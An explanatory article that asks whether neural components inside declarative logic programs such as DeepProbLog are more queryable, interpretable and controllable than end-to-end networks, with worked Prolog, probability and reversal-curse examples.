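# Neuro-symbolic systems with declarative interfaces: are their neural components more interpretable and controllable than end-to-end networks?

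## What do declarative, interpretable and controllable mean for a learned component?

A neuro-symbolic system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from written statements, usually in some form of logic. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, count the integration of learning and reasoning among the key challenges of AI. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, include a method only when symbolic structures with a well-defined meaning take part directly in learning or inference, which excludes a language model that only retrieves documents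 or calls a tool.

Much of the interest in neuro-symbolic systems comes from dissatisfaction with neural networks used alone. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) designed DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic, and complained that deep learning produces black boxes that "can neither be understood nor modified by domain experts". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. She may want to know whether a bone spur contributed to a grade of "severe", or what the grade would be without one. She cannot put either question to a network that goes straight from pixels to a grade. The designers of neuro-symbolic systems hope that a network inside a logic program will be easier to question and correct, because the program around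 it consists of statements that an expert can read and rewrite.

### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a general procedure derives answers to queries. The best-known language for writing such programs is Prolog, which dates from 1972. Endriss (2021), in *An Introduction to Prolog Programming*, starts with four facts about the sizes of animals:

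```
bigger(elephant, horse).
bigger(horse, donkey).
bigger(donkey, dog).
bigger(donkey, monkey).
```

Here `bigger` is a predicate, a named relation that holds or fails for given things. A query checks whether a statement holds. The query `bigger(donkey, dog)` returns yes because the program contains that fact. The query `bigger(elephant, monkey)` returns no, even though elephants are bigger than monkeys, because "no" means only that nothing in the program proves the statement.

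One could type in the five missing comparisons by hand. Endriss writes two rules instead, which define a new predicate. The first takes over the stated facts:

```
is_bigger(X, Y) :- bigger(X, Y).
```

Capital letters mark variables and the sign `:-` means "if", so X is bigger than Y if there is a fact to that effect. The second rule builds chains:

```
is_bigger(X, Y) :- bigger(X, Z), is_bigger(Z, Y).
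```

The comma means "and". X is bigger than Y if there is a fact that X is bigger than a third animal Z, and Z is bigger than Y.

To answer `is_bigger(elephant, monkey)`, Prolog searches for a fact or a rule whose left-hand side matches the query. This matching, called unification, finds values for variables that make two expressions the same. Here X becomes `elephant` and Y becomes `monkey`. Replacing variables with particular things is called instantiation. The first rule fails because no fact compares the two animals. The second rule requires some Z that is smaller than the elephant, and the fact `bigger(elephant, horse)` allows Z to be `horse`. Prolog must then prove `is_bigger(horse, monkey)`. Applying the second rule again, with `donkey` as Z, leaves `is_bigger(donkey, monkey)`, which follows from a stated fact. A variable must have the same value throughout an expression, so a query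 such as `bigger(X, X)` would match none of the four facts.

The same six lines answer four kinds of question.

| Query | In English | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_bigger(elephant, monkey)` | Is an elephant bigger than a monkey? | yes |
| `is_bigger(X, donkey)` | Which animals are bigger than a donkey? | horse, elephant |
| `is_bigger(donkey, Y)` | Which animals are smaller than a donkey? | dog, monkey |
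| `is_bigger(X, Y)` | Which pairs stand in this relation? | nine pairs, four stated and five derived |

The same program answers each of these queries without separate code. It does not mark either argument as the input or the output, so whoever asks decides which one is unknown. *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Hinnerichs, Manhaeve et al., 2024) calls this property declarativeness and regards it as fundamental to reasoning systems, which can answer arbitrary queries over arbitrary knowledge bases. A component is declarative if it states what holds and people can query it with any of its arguments unknown.

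Because the knowledge is separate from the procedure that uses it, people can also change the knowledge freely. If someone adds the fact `bigger(whale, elephant)`, the next query for animals bigger than a donkey also returns the whale, and the list of pairs grows from nine to fourteen. A new predicate such as `swims(whale)` can be queried as soon as it is in the file. Neither addition requires training, and all the earlier pairs still hold. Different people can also write the facts and the rules. Endriss imagines that someone gathered the facts by comparing animals at the local zoo, while an engineer who may know nothing about animals wrote the rules.

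### A network is a function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Manhaeve and colleagues write it as ŷ = M(x | Θ), where x is the input, Θ the parameters and ŷ the predicted output. For a network that reads handwritten digits, x is an image and ŷ is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, one for each digit, that add up to 1. Training uses examples that pair an input with its correct output. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the correct outputs, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

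Whatever such a network has learned is in its parameters Θ, and nobody can add a sentence to Θ. The network also works in only one direction. The digit network can classify an image as a 3, but a user cannot give it a 3 and ask for a matching image. Hinnerichs and colleagues attribute this to networks being functional, which in this sense is the opposite of declarative. A network's inputs and outputs cannot be swapped, so unification fails whenever the image is the unknown. They extend the point to image generators, which turn noise or an internal code into a picture and so also work in one direction.

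An end-to-end network learns to map raw input to final output, and its builders impose no named steps in between. Engineers also speak of end-to-end training when all the parts of a system learn together from the final answers. Manhaeve and colleagues describe DeepProbLog as trainable end to end in this second sense, but it has named intermediate steps, so it is not an end-to-end network as defined here.

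"Declarative" is also used in a different sense by Gould, Hartley and Campbell in *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019), for a network layer whose output is the solution of an optimisation problem. The designer specifies what makes an output y best for a given input x, and a solver finds that y. *Exploiting Problem Structure in Deep Declarative Networks* (2022) lists differentiable optimisation and implicit layers as other names for the technique. Such a layer can guarantee, for instance, that its output is a geometrically valid rotation. But it still computes y from x, so it does not accept queries with x unknown.

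### Perception and reasoning

The neuro-symbolic systems discussed here have two stages. In the perception stage, a network turns raw input into concepts, which are named intermediate quantities such as "this digit is a 3". In the reasoning stage, logic turns the concepts into an answer. A logic program represents the network as a neural predicate, a predicate whose truth or probability the network computes. The usual example is `digit(Image, Number)`, which a rule for adding two handwritten digits can use like any other predicate.

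*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two stages with a self-driving car. The network receives a dashcam image and returns a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. A person has written the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

A system based on probabilistic logic adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts in which the rule requires a stop. If the concepts are independent, a red light without a pedestrian has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a red light with a pedestrian has 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a pedestrian without a red light has 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability that the car should stop is therefore 0.92. The green light makes no difference because it is not in the rule.

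De Smet and De Raedt propose this pattern as the general definition that the field lacks. Under this definition, a system takes every possible assignment of values to the symbols and multiplies a logical value, which represents whether the formula holds under that assignment, by a degree of belief, which typically comes from a network. It then aggregates the products. Fuzzy logic systems, in which a statement can be partly true, fit the same definition with a different choice of logical value.

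A concept bottleneck model, which is closely related to neuro-symbolic systems, first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, such as "bone spur", and then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. A person can correct a predicted concept and let the model recompute the answer, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. Their models learn both stages from data, so they contain no written rules, and the training examples include labels for the concepts. Most neuro-symbolic predictors learn only from the final answers, without concept labels, which are expensive to collect.

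### Three claims

DeepProbLog's designers complained that experts can neither understand neural networks nor modify them. Declarativeness adds a third ability, choosing what to ask the system. The hope that a declarative interface will help therefore involves three claims, about querying, inspection and control, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

The claim about querying, that people can ask a component more kinds of question than an end-to-end network would answer, is the easiest to check. As in the animal example, `digit(Image, Number)` allows four kinds: both arguments known, the number unknown, the image unknown, or both unknown. A researcher can train the component on one kind and count how many of the others it answers.

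The claim about inspection is that people can see what the component has learned and how an answer arose. A component that allows this is interpretable, although *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency comes in several grades. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work out its output for a given input, and decomposable if a person can understand each part separately. A further grade, algorithmic transparency, refers to the training algorithm in Lipton's essay but to the path from input to output in the 2026 paper.

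The animal program is simulatable because a person can derive all nine pairs by hand. The car's rule is also simulatable, but the network that supplies its inputs is not. Designers can make such a system partly decomposable by separating perception from reasoning and naming every quantity passed between them. With an end-to-end network, researchers have to search the hidden layers for concepts after training, and Koh and colleagues point out that this search can fail because the network never learned those concepts.

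Control means that people can change what the component does and predict the result. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, uses a broader notion that covers control over a system by a human or another external agent, including the transfer of control from one to the other. It treats the effectiveness of control as testable. The narrower kind is testable too. If a passenger sees that the "red light" is only a reflection and sets that concept to zero, the probability of stopping drops from 0.92 to 0.2, the probability due to the pedestrian alone. If an engineer instead removed pedestrians from the rule, it would drop to 0.9. Anyone can work out both numbers before making the change. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists another intervention, in which the user edits the raw input to switch a concept on or off. People can edit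 the input of any network, though, so this option does not favour a declarative interface.

A component can be interpretable and controllable without being declarative. Concept bottleneck models have named intermediate steps that users can correct, but they can't produce an x-ray from the concept "bone spur". A component could also be declarative without being interpretable, if it could generate a convincing image of every digit but gave no indication of why it classified a smudged 7 as a 1.

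### Reading the rules and reading the network

A person who inspects the car's software can easily read the rule about red lights and pedestrians, but a person wrote that rule, and it would be just as readable without the network. The rule doesn't show what in the image raises the network's `red_light` output. An explanation such as "the car stopped because of a red light" therefore combines a known rule with a learned judgement that the designer has named `red_light`.

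Ordinary logic programs also use names of this sort, but the names do little harm in them. Endriss remarks that whether the world a program describes has anything to do with the real one is entirely up to the programmer. The answers about elephants follow from the facts whatever the word "elephant" stands for. With a neural predicate, the network has to learn the link between the name and the world, and the program contains no statement of that link that anyone could check.

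Marconato and colleagues count interpretability and the reuse of learned concepts in new tasks among the benefits of neuro-symbolic predictors, but only if the concepts have acquired the right meaning. Training on final answers does not ensure this, because a network can reach correct answers through wrong concepts, a failure they call a reasoning shortcut. Control depends on the same condition. Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to achieve much where the predicted concepts do not match the true ones, and they suggest estimating the match by measuring the model's concept accuracy on held-out examples. That check requires concept labels, which most neuro-symbolic systems are designed to work without.

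## Why does a neural network stop a logic program from answering every query?

A logic program can answer queries with any argument left unknown only if every predicate in the proof can supply values for its own unknown arguments. A neural predicate usually cannot do this. Hinnerichs and colleagues give two reasons. First, a neural network is a function, whereas logic works with relations. Second, the networks in these systems are classifiers, which learn how probable each label is for a given input but not which inputs are likely. The remedy depends on which reason is responsible.

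### Functions and relations

A relation is a set of combinations, such as the four pairs of animals in `bigger`, whereas a function gives exactly one output for each input. The relation between images and digits pairs each image of a digit with a single digit, but countless images show the same digit. A digit classifier typically turns 784 pixel values into ten probabilities, which hold far too little information to restore the pixels, so it can't simply run backwards.

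Hinnerichs and colleagues show what this does to a proof. Their program adds two handwritten digits with one rule:

```
addition(Img1, Img2, Sum) :-
    digit(Img1, D1), digit(Img2, D2), Sum is D2 + D1.
```

Suppose `img3` is an image of a 3 and someone asks `addition(img3, X, 7)`, which means "what image, added to this one, makes 7?" Unification matches the query with the left-hand side of the rule, so `Img1` becomes `img3`, `Sum` becomes 7 and `Img2` stays unknown. The first condition, `digit(img3, D1)`, runs the network on the image and yields 3. Of the ten possible values of `D2`, only 4 makes the sum 7. The proof still needs an X for which `digit(X, 4)` holds, but the network has no image to take as input, so the proof stops.

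If `digit` were an ordinary predicate with a fact such as `digit(img52, 4)`, unification would set X to `img52` and the proof would succeed. When a classifier implements the predicate, the queries divide as follows, where `img4` is an image of a 4.

| Query | In English | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `digit(img3, 3)` | Is this an image of a 3? | works |
| `digit(img3, N)` | Which digit does this image show? | works |
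| `digit(X, 3)` | What does an image of a 3 look like? | fails |
| `digit(X, N)` | Which images go with which digits? | fails |
| `addition(img3, img4, 7)` | Do these two images add up to 7? | works |
| `addition(img3, img4, S)` | What do these two images add up to? | works |
| `addition(img3, X, 7)` | Which image completes the sum? | fails |
| `addition(X, Y, 7)` | Which pairs of images add up to 7? | fails |

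The query `addition(img3, X, 7)` fails even though the rules correctly imply that the missing digit is a 4. A programmer who wanted only the number could write a rule that returns it.

### What a classifier never learns

The second reason concerns probability. Write p(digit | image) for the probability of a digit given an image, which is what a classifier computes. The query `digit(X, 4)` needs the opposite, p(image | digit), which says how common each image is among images of a 4. Bayes' rule connects the two:

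p(image | digit) = p(digit | image) × p(image) / p(digit)

The classifier supplies the first factor on the right, p(digit | image). The second factor, p(image), is how common the image is among all images. The denominator, p(digit), also depends on p(image), since it is the sum of p(digit | image) × p(image) over all images. Training a classifier does not require p(image), because the loss only compares the predicted label with the correct one.

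A small example proves that this gap matters. Suppose only four images exist, and two collections contain them in different proportions.

| Image | Classifier's probability of "3" | Share of collection 1 | Share of collection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| round 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| flat-topped 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| open 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| closed 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same classifier is perfect on both collections. But an image of a 3 is round with probability 1 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 in collection 1 and 1 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 in collection 2. A procedure that uses only the classifier must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one.

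If we add a fifth image, of random static, that occurs in neither collection, the classifier can label it "3" with full confidence and remain perfect on both. A search for the image with the highest score for "3" may therefore return static. Such a search sometimes works. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that generated convincing images from classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. That training affects a classifier's response to unusual images, which ordinary training does not determine.

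A programmer can also supply p(image) from outside the network. If the program lists a thousand stored images, a rule can run the classifier on each one and return those it labels 4. In terms of Bayes' rule, the list assigns probability 1/1000 to each stored image and zero to all others. The query then succeeds, but it can only return an image already on the list.

### Generators are one-directional too

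An image generator could answer `digit(X, 4)` by generating an image of a 4, but it could not answer `digit(img3, N)`, which asks for the label of a given image. McAlister and Szymanski (2026) note in *Joint Flow Matching* that, with most generative models, going from image to label takes either a separate classifier or computationally intensive approximate inference.

Using a separate network for each direction would cover both queries, but nothing would keep the networks consistent. The generator could draw a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9, and the program would then give contradictory answers about the same predicate.

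Some generators can be used as classifiers by applying Bayes' rule. McAlister and Szymanski describe earlier work that adds noise to an image, uses a generator to restore it once for each candidate label, and picks the label that gives the best restoration. This is feasible because there are only ten digits to try, whereas inverting a classifier this way would mean trying every possible image.

### Models of the joint distribution

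A more thorough solution is to learn the joint distribution p(image, digit), the probability of each image and digit occurring together, which determines both conditional probabilities. Of the various models that do this, the one by Grathwohl and colleagues is the best test of the diagnosis because it keeps the classifier's architecture.

A classifier first computes a score for each digit, called a logit. It then converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to all the scores of an image doesn't change these probabilities. Suppose one image has scores of 2 for "3" and 0 for "4", and another has scores of 5 and 3. The classifier gives both images a probability of 0.88 of being a 3. The overall level of the scores therefore has no effect on classification, and Grathwohl and colleagues use it to represent p(image). They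 define

p(image, digit) = exp(score(image, digit)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Under this definition the second image is about twenty times as probable as the first, since e³ is about 20. This is an energy-based model, "energy" being the name for the negative of the score.

The network is still a function, but it now takes an image and a digit as input and outputs a score for the pair. To find the digit in an image, the system compares the scores of the ten digits. To find an image of a 4, it starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the score for "4", adding a little noise at each step. The missing queries are therefore ruled out by a training objective that ignores the images and the lack of a procedure for finding an unknown image, not by the network being a function. The prototype-based remedy that Hinnerichs and colleagues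 propose also consists of networks that are functions.

Nobody can compute Z, a sum over all possible images, so training has to raise the scores of real images and lower the scores of images that the model generates. The model therefore has to generate images throughout training, which takes about 20 steps of pixel changes per update, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). Later versions need less compute and are more stable, but they either keep this loop or use a second network to generate the images instead. Because Z is unknown, the scores show how many times more probable one image is than another, but not how probable either is.

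Probabilistic circuits avoid the unknown constant. A circuit computes a joint probability through layers of weighted sums and products, arranged so that it can sum exactly over any unknown variables. *SLASH* (2021) introduced a language of the same name that puts these circuits inside neural predicates, and reported that it can handle incomplete data. *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2023), on the same language, describes a much richer set of queries than a classifier allows. However, a SLASH program marks each variable of a query as an input or an output, and Hinnerichs and colleagues object that the system needs explicit training for each generative task. A joint model inside the predicate is therefore not enough to make the whole system declarative.

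Invertible networks are a third option. McAlister and Szymanski train a network to transform an image and a label together in small reversible steps. Running it forward turns noise into an image and the label into noise, and running it backward turns the image into noise and recovers the label. Both directions come from the same joint distribution, so they agree by construction, although the proof covers only continuous labels.

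The table compares these models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The image score is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. The figures for joint flow matching come from McAlister and Szymanski and the others from Grathwohl and colleagues, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

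| Model | Type | Accuracy | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | classifier only | 95.8% | none |
| NCSN | generator only | none | 25.3 |
| Glow | invertible, older | 67.6% | 48.9 |
| Joint energy-based model | energy-based | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| Joint flow matching | invertible, 2026 | 90.7% | 33.6 |

Each joint model does worse on either task than a model specialised for that task. However, joint training accounts for only 0.7 points of the energy-based model's loss of accuracy. The rest arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard component, from the network, which by itself lowered the classifier's accuracy to 93.6%.

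Two-way models can also help with inspection. McAlister and Szymanski ran a model backwards to turn photographs into noise, then forwards again under a different label. When they changed one photograph's label to "ship" or "truck", its plain background gained a horizon, which suggests that the model associates those classes with horizons. A user of an ordinary classifier would have had to suspect this beforehand and design a test for it. McAlister and Szymanski add that nothing guarantees a match between what the model has learned and what the label means.

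### The reversal curse

Language models have a related difficulty with facts. Most are autoregressive, meaning they predict each word from the words before it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

"The Reversal Curse" used facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", which no model could have met before. One group of 30 facts always had the name first, and another always had the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases. The study trained GPT-3 further on these sentences, then tested it on the first two groups in both directions. For facts with the description first, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time when the question gave the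 description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. For facts with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time when given the name and 0.0% when given the description. In the latter case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. If the prompt itself contains "A is B", the model easily infers "B is A", so the failure concerns facts stored in the parameters.

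*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) partly attributes a model's ability to handle a relation R but not its inverse to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which doubles the training text.

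By 2026 the gap between direct and reverse questions was much smaller in large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. But training text may state many of these facts in both orders, so the test is less strict than one with invented celebrities.

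The strict test is still difficult. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts and then trained it to reason about them. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through names one by one, recalling each person's description and comparing it with the question. It did much better than chance but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. Without reasoning, it failed completely, even with 16 attempts.

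This procedure is the same as running a classifier over a list of stored images. It can work because a model that learns to predict every word of "A is B" learns both p(A), the probability of the name, and p(B | A), the probability of the description given the name. By Bayes' rule, these determine p(A | B), but the language model lacks a reliable way to combine them. A digit classifier doesn't learn p(image), so reasoning over its outputs could not recover an image. It also cannot produce images, whereas a language model can at least produce a name, even if it is wrong.

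Changing the training helps language models, as it helps classifiers. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. Accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities rose from near zero to 86.4%, but fell to zero if training never hid the name. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached 50% with an ordinary autoregressive model by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no reversed facts, but they do require the model to predict the word "Alice".

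Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, also suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that they learn from context on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, call this incomplete, because hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to predict A from a B on its right, while the reverse question has B on the left. They prove for a one-layer model that the link from B to A is stored independently of position, so training in one order can help in the other. Masked diffusion models still fail on some reversals, and *DiffER* (2026) attributes some of these failures to masks that hide only half a name, such as the "New" in "New York", which lets the model guess the hidden half from the visible one.

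Even a model that answers in both directions may not store a fact the way a logic program does. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared their models' internal states and found that a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries, although their methods could have missed a more complicated link. This matters for control because replacing `bigger(horse, donkey)` in a logic program changes the answers in both directions, while *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that editing a language model's parameters can change the answer in one direction but not the other.

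## How does DeepProbLog connect a network to a logic program, and what can be asked of it?

DeepProbLog uses the outputs of an ordinary classifier, which still maps only from image to label, as probabilities of facts in a logic program. Users can then ask questions that an end-to-end network cannot answer, such as which digits the system read when it added two images. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) presented the first version. The language extends ProbLog, a probabilistic relative of Prolog from 2007, and inherits most of its query types from it.

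### Facts with probabilities

A ProbLog program consists of rules and probabilistic facts. A probabilistic fact, written `p::f`, is true with probability p and false with probability 1 − p, independently of the other facts. Manhaeve and colleagues use a variant of a well-known example about a burglar alarm:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
0.4::hears_alarm(john).
alarm :- burglary.
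alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

Each of the four facts can be true or false, which makes 16 combinations. Once we fix a combination, the rules settle everything else, and the result is a possible world. In the world where only `burglary` and `hears_alarm(mary)` are true, for instance, the alarm goes off and Mary calls. The probability of a world w is a product over the probabilistic facts:

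P(w) = (product of p over the facts true in w) × (product of 1 − p over the facts false in w)

For the world just described this is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024. The probability of a query q is a sum over worlds:

P(q) = sum of P(w) over all worlds w in which q is true

For `calls(mary)` the sum is 0.14. The same result comes more quickly from multiplying the probability that Mary hears the alarm, 0.5, by the probability that at least one of the two causes occurs, 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.3 for the second probability, because it counts the worlds with both a burglary and an earthquake twice.

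A user can also ask about causes after observing an effect. The probability of q given evidence e is P(q and e) / P(e). If Mary calls, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36, and that of an earthquake rises from 0.2 to about 0.71. According to *Inference in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted CNF's* (2012), earlier research on such languages had concentrated on single queries without evidence. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) presents a new version, ProbLog2, that accepts evidence about any statement in the program. It can also find the most likely joint state of all the facts, which in this case is an earthquake without a burglary.

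Some facts exclude one another, and ProbLog has a notation for them called an annotated disjunction:

```
0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).
```

The semicolon means "or", and this line makes exactly one of the three true.

### A classifier as a source of facts

A digit classifier also chooses among options that exclude one another, with ten probabilities that add up to 1. DeepProbLog therefore lets a network supply the numbers in an annotated disjunction. The complete program for adding two handwritten digits has two lines, the `addition` rule given earlier and this declaration:

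```
nn(m_digit, [Img], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Img, D).
```

The declaration is a neural annotated disjunction. It names a network, `m_digit`, its input Img, its output D and the values that D can take. For a particular image, DeepProbLog runs the network and replaces the line with ten ordinary facts, from `p0::digit(img, 0)` to `p9::digit(img, 9)`, where p0 to p9 are the network's outputs. The result is a ProbLog program, so the definitions of worlds and query probabilities apply unchanged. Networks with a single yes-or-no output have a shorter form, the neural fact, which Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate with a network that judges whether two images are similar.

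The declaration lists the possible values of D but none for Img. Hinnerichs and colleagues consider this missing domain the main obstacle to queries such as `digit(X, 4)`.

### From query to answer

Suppose `img_a` shows a 0, `img_b` shows a 1, and a user asks for the probability of `addition(img_a, img_b, 1)`. DeepProbLog starts by instantiating the rules. It works backwards from the query and keeps only what could help to prove it. Digits above 1 cannot be part of a sum of 1, so two instances of the rule remain:

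```
addition(img_a, img_b, 1) :- digit(img_a, 0), digit(img_b, 1).
addition(img_a, img_b, 1) :- digit(img_a, 1), digit(img_b, 0).
```

It then runs the network on both images. In the example of Manhaeve and colleagues, the outputs are:

```
0.8::digit(img_a, 0); 0.1::digit(img_a, 1).
0.2::digit(img_b, 0); 0.6::digit(img_b, 1).
```

The probabilities in each line add up to less than 1 because the network gives the rest to the digits from 2 to 9.

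Next, DeepProbLog rewrites the instantiated rules as a formula of propositional logic, which contains no variables. Let a0 stand for "`img_a` is a 0", b1 for "`img_b` is a 1", and so on. The query is true exactly when

(a0 and b1) or (a1 and b0)

is true. DeepProbLog compiles this formula into a form in which the alternatives of every "or" exclude one another and the parts of every "and" are independent. It can then replace each "or" with addition, each "and" with multiplication and each fact with its probability. The result is an arithmetic circuit. The two readings of the images already exclude one another, so compilation changes little here. In the alarm example it matters more, because "burglary or earthquake" has to become "burglary, or earthquake without burglary", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and avoids the double counting.

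Evaluating the circuit for the two images gives the answer:

P(sum is 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The shape of the circuit depends on the program and the query but not on what the images show. Two digits have 19 possible sums, so 19 circuits are enough for every pair of images, and DeepProbLog stores them to save time.

### Asking which digits the network read

The circuit has one branch for each reading of the images, so a user can ask how much each reading contributed. Given that the sum is 1, the reading "0 then 1" has probability 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, and "1 then 0" has the remaining 0.04. This is the same calculation as for burglaries after Mary's call.

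The figure of 0.96 is exact for the model because it is calculated from the same terms that produced the 0.50, whereas a post-hoc explanation of an end-to-end network may misdescribe how the network reached its output. The figure can still mislead a user who looks at it alone. Suppose the network gave most of the probability for both images to other digits, so that its four outputs were ten times smaller, at 0.08 and 0.01 for `img_a` and 0.02 and 0.06 for `img_b`. The probability of a sum of 1 would then be 0.005, yet "0 then 1" would still account for 0.96 of it. The 0.96 is conditional on the sum being 1, so a user also needs the probability of that sum.

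A user can also ask how much the answer depends on one of the network's outputs. If the network's probability that `img_a` is a 0 rose from 0.8 to 0.9, and the probabilities of the digits 2 to 9 fell by the same total, the probability of the sum would rise by 0.1 × 0.6, to 0.56.

### How the sum trains the network

The training examples for addition are pairs of images labeled with their sum. The individual digits have no labels, so this is distant supervision. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program assigns to the correct sum. Training must adjust the network using only the label on the sum.

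The circuit links the network to the logic program because it consists only of additions and multiplications, which are easy to differentiate. In the example, P = a0 × b1 + a1 × b0, so the derivative of P with respect to a0 is b1.

| Network output | Current value | Change in P per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| a0: `img_a` is a 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| a1: `img_a` is a 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b0: `img_b` is a 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
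| b1: `img_b` is a 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

DeepProbLog computes these derivatives together with the probability. Every node of the circuit holds a pair, consisting of a value and its derivatives. An addition node adds both parts. A multiplication node applies the product rule, so that (u, u′) and (v, v′) become (uv, vu′ + uv′). For a parameter θ of the network, the chain rule then gives

dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ)

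where L is the loss and pᵢ are the network's outputs. The factor dL/dP comes from the loss, dP/dpᵢ from the circuit, and dpᵢ/dθ from ordinary backpropagation inside the network. Both images use the same network, so training adds up their contributions.

All four derivatives in the table are positive, but the network's outputs for an image must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise. When the network trains on the pair, the push on its score for each digit equals the digit's probability given the sum, minus its current probability. The probabilities given the sum, which a user can also query as an explanation, therefore serve as the network's training label. For `img_a`, the push is 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16 for the digit 0, 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06 for the digit 1, and −0.1 for all the other digits together.

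This works well as long as the explanation is right. If the network had initially given "1 then 0" the higher probability, training on the same pair would have raised that probability further, and only other examples, such as two 0s with a sum of 0, could have corrected it. Other examples are not always enough. In some tests by Manhaeve and colleagues, the network learned wrong concepts, such as mistaking queens for aces.

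### The addition test

Manhaeve and colleagues compared the two-line program with a convolutional network, the standard type for images, that took both images as input and chose among the 19 possible sums. The table shows how often each predicted the right sum on test images, with the spread of results after the ± sign.

| Training pairs | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.46% ± 0.49 | 97.20% ± 0.45 |
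| 3,000 | 78.32% ± 2.14 | 92.18% ± 1.57 |
| 300 | 23.64% ± 1.75 | 67.19% ± 25.05 |

DeepProbLog did better at every size, and its lead grew as the data shrank. The convolutional network has to learn to handle 100 combinations of digits, while the network inside DeepProbLog only has to tell ten digits apart, because the program contains the rule for addition. With 300 pairs, however, results varied greatly between runs, with a spread of 25 points.

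These figures measure accuracy and data efficiency, not interpretability, since a system could predict sums better without anyone understanding it better. KU Leuven's *DeepProbLog*, a short overview of the language, includes a comparison that is more relevant to querying. After training on sums alone, the network inside DeepProbLog can recognise single digits, whereas the convolutional network can only classify sums. DeepProbLog can therefore answer at least two kinds of question after training on one kind of example, and programs with other rules can also use its digit network.

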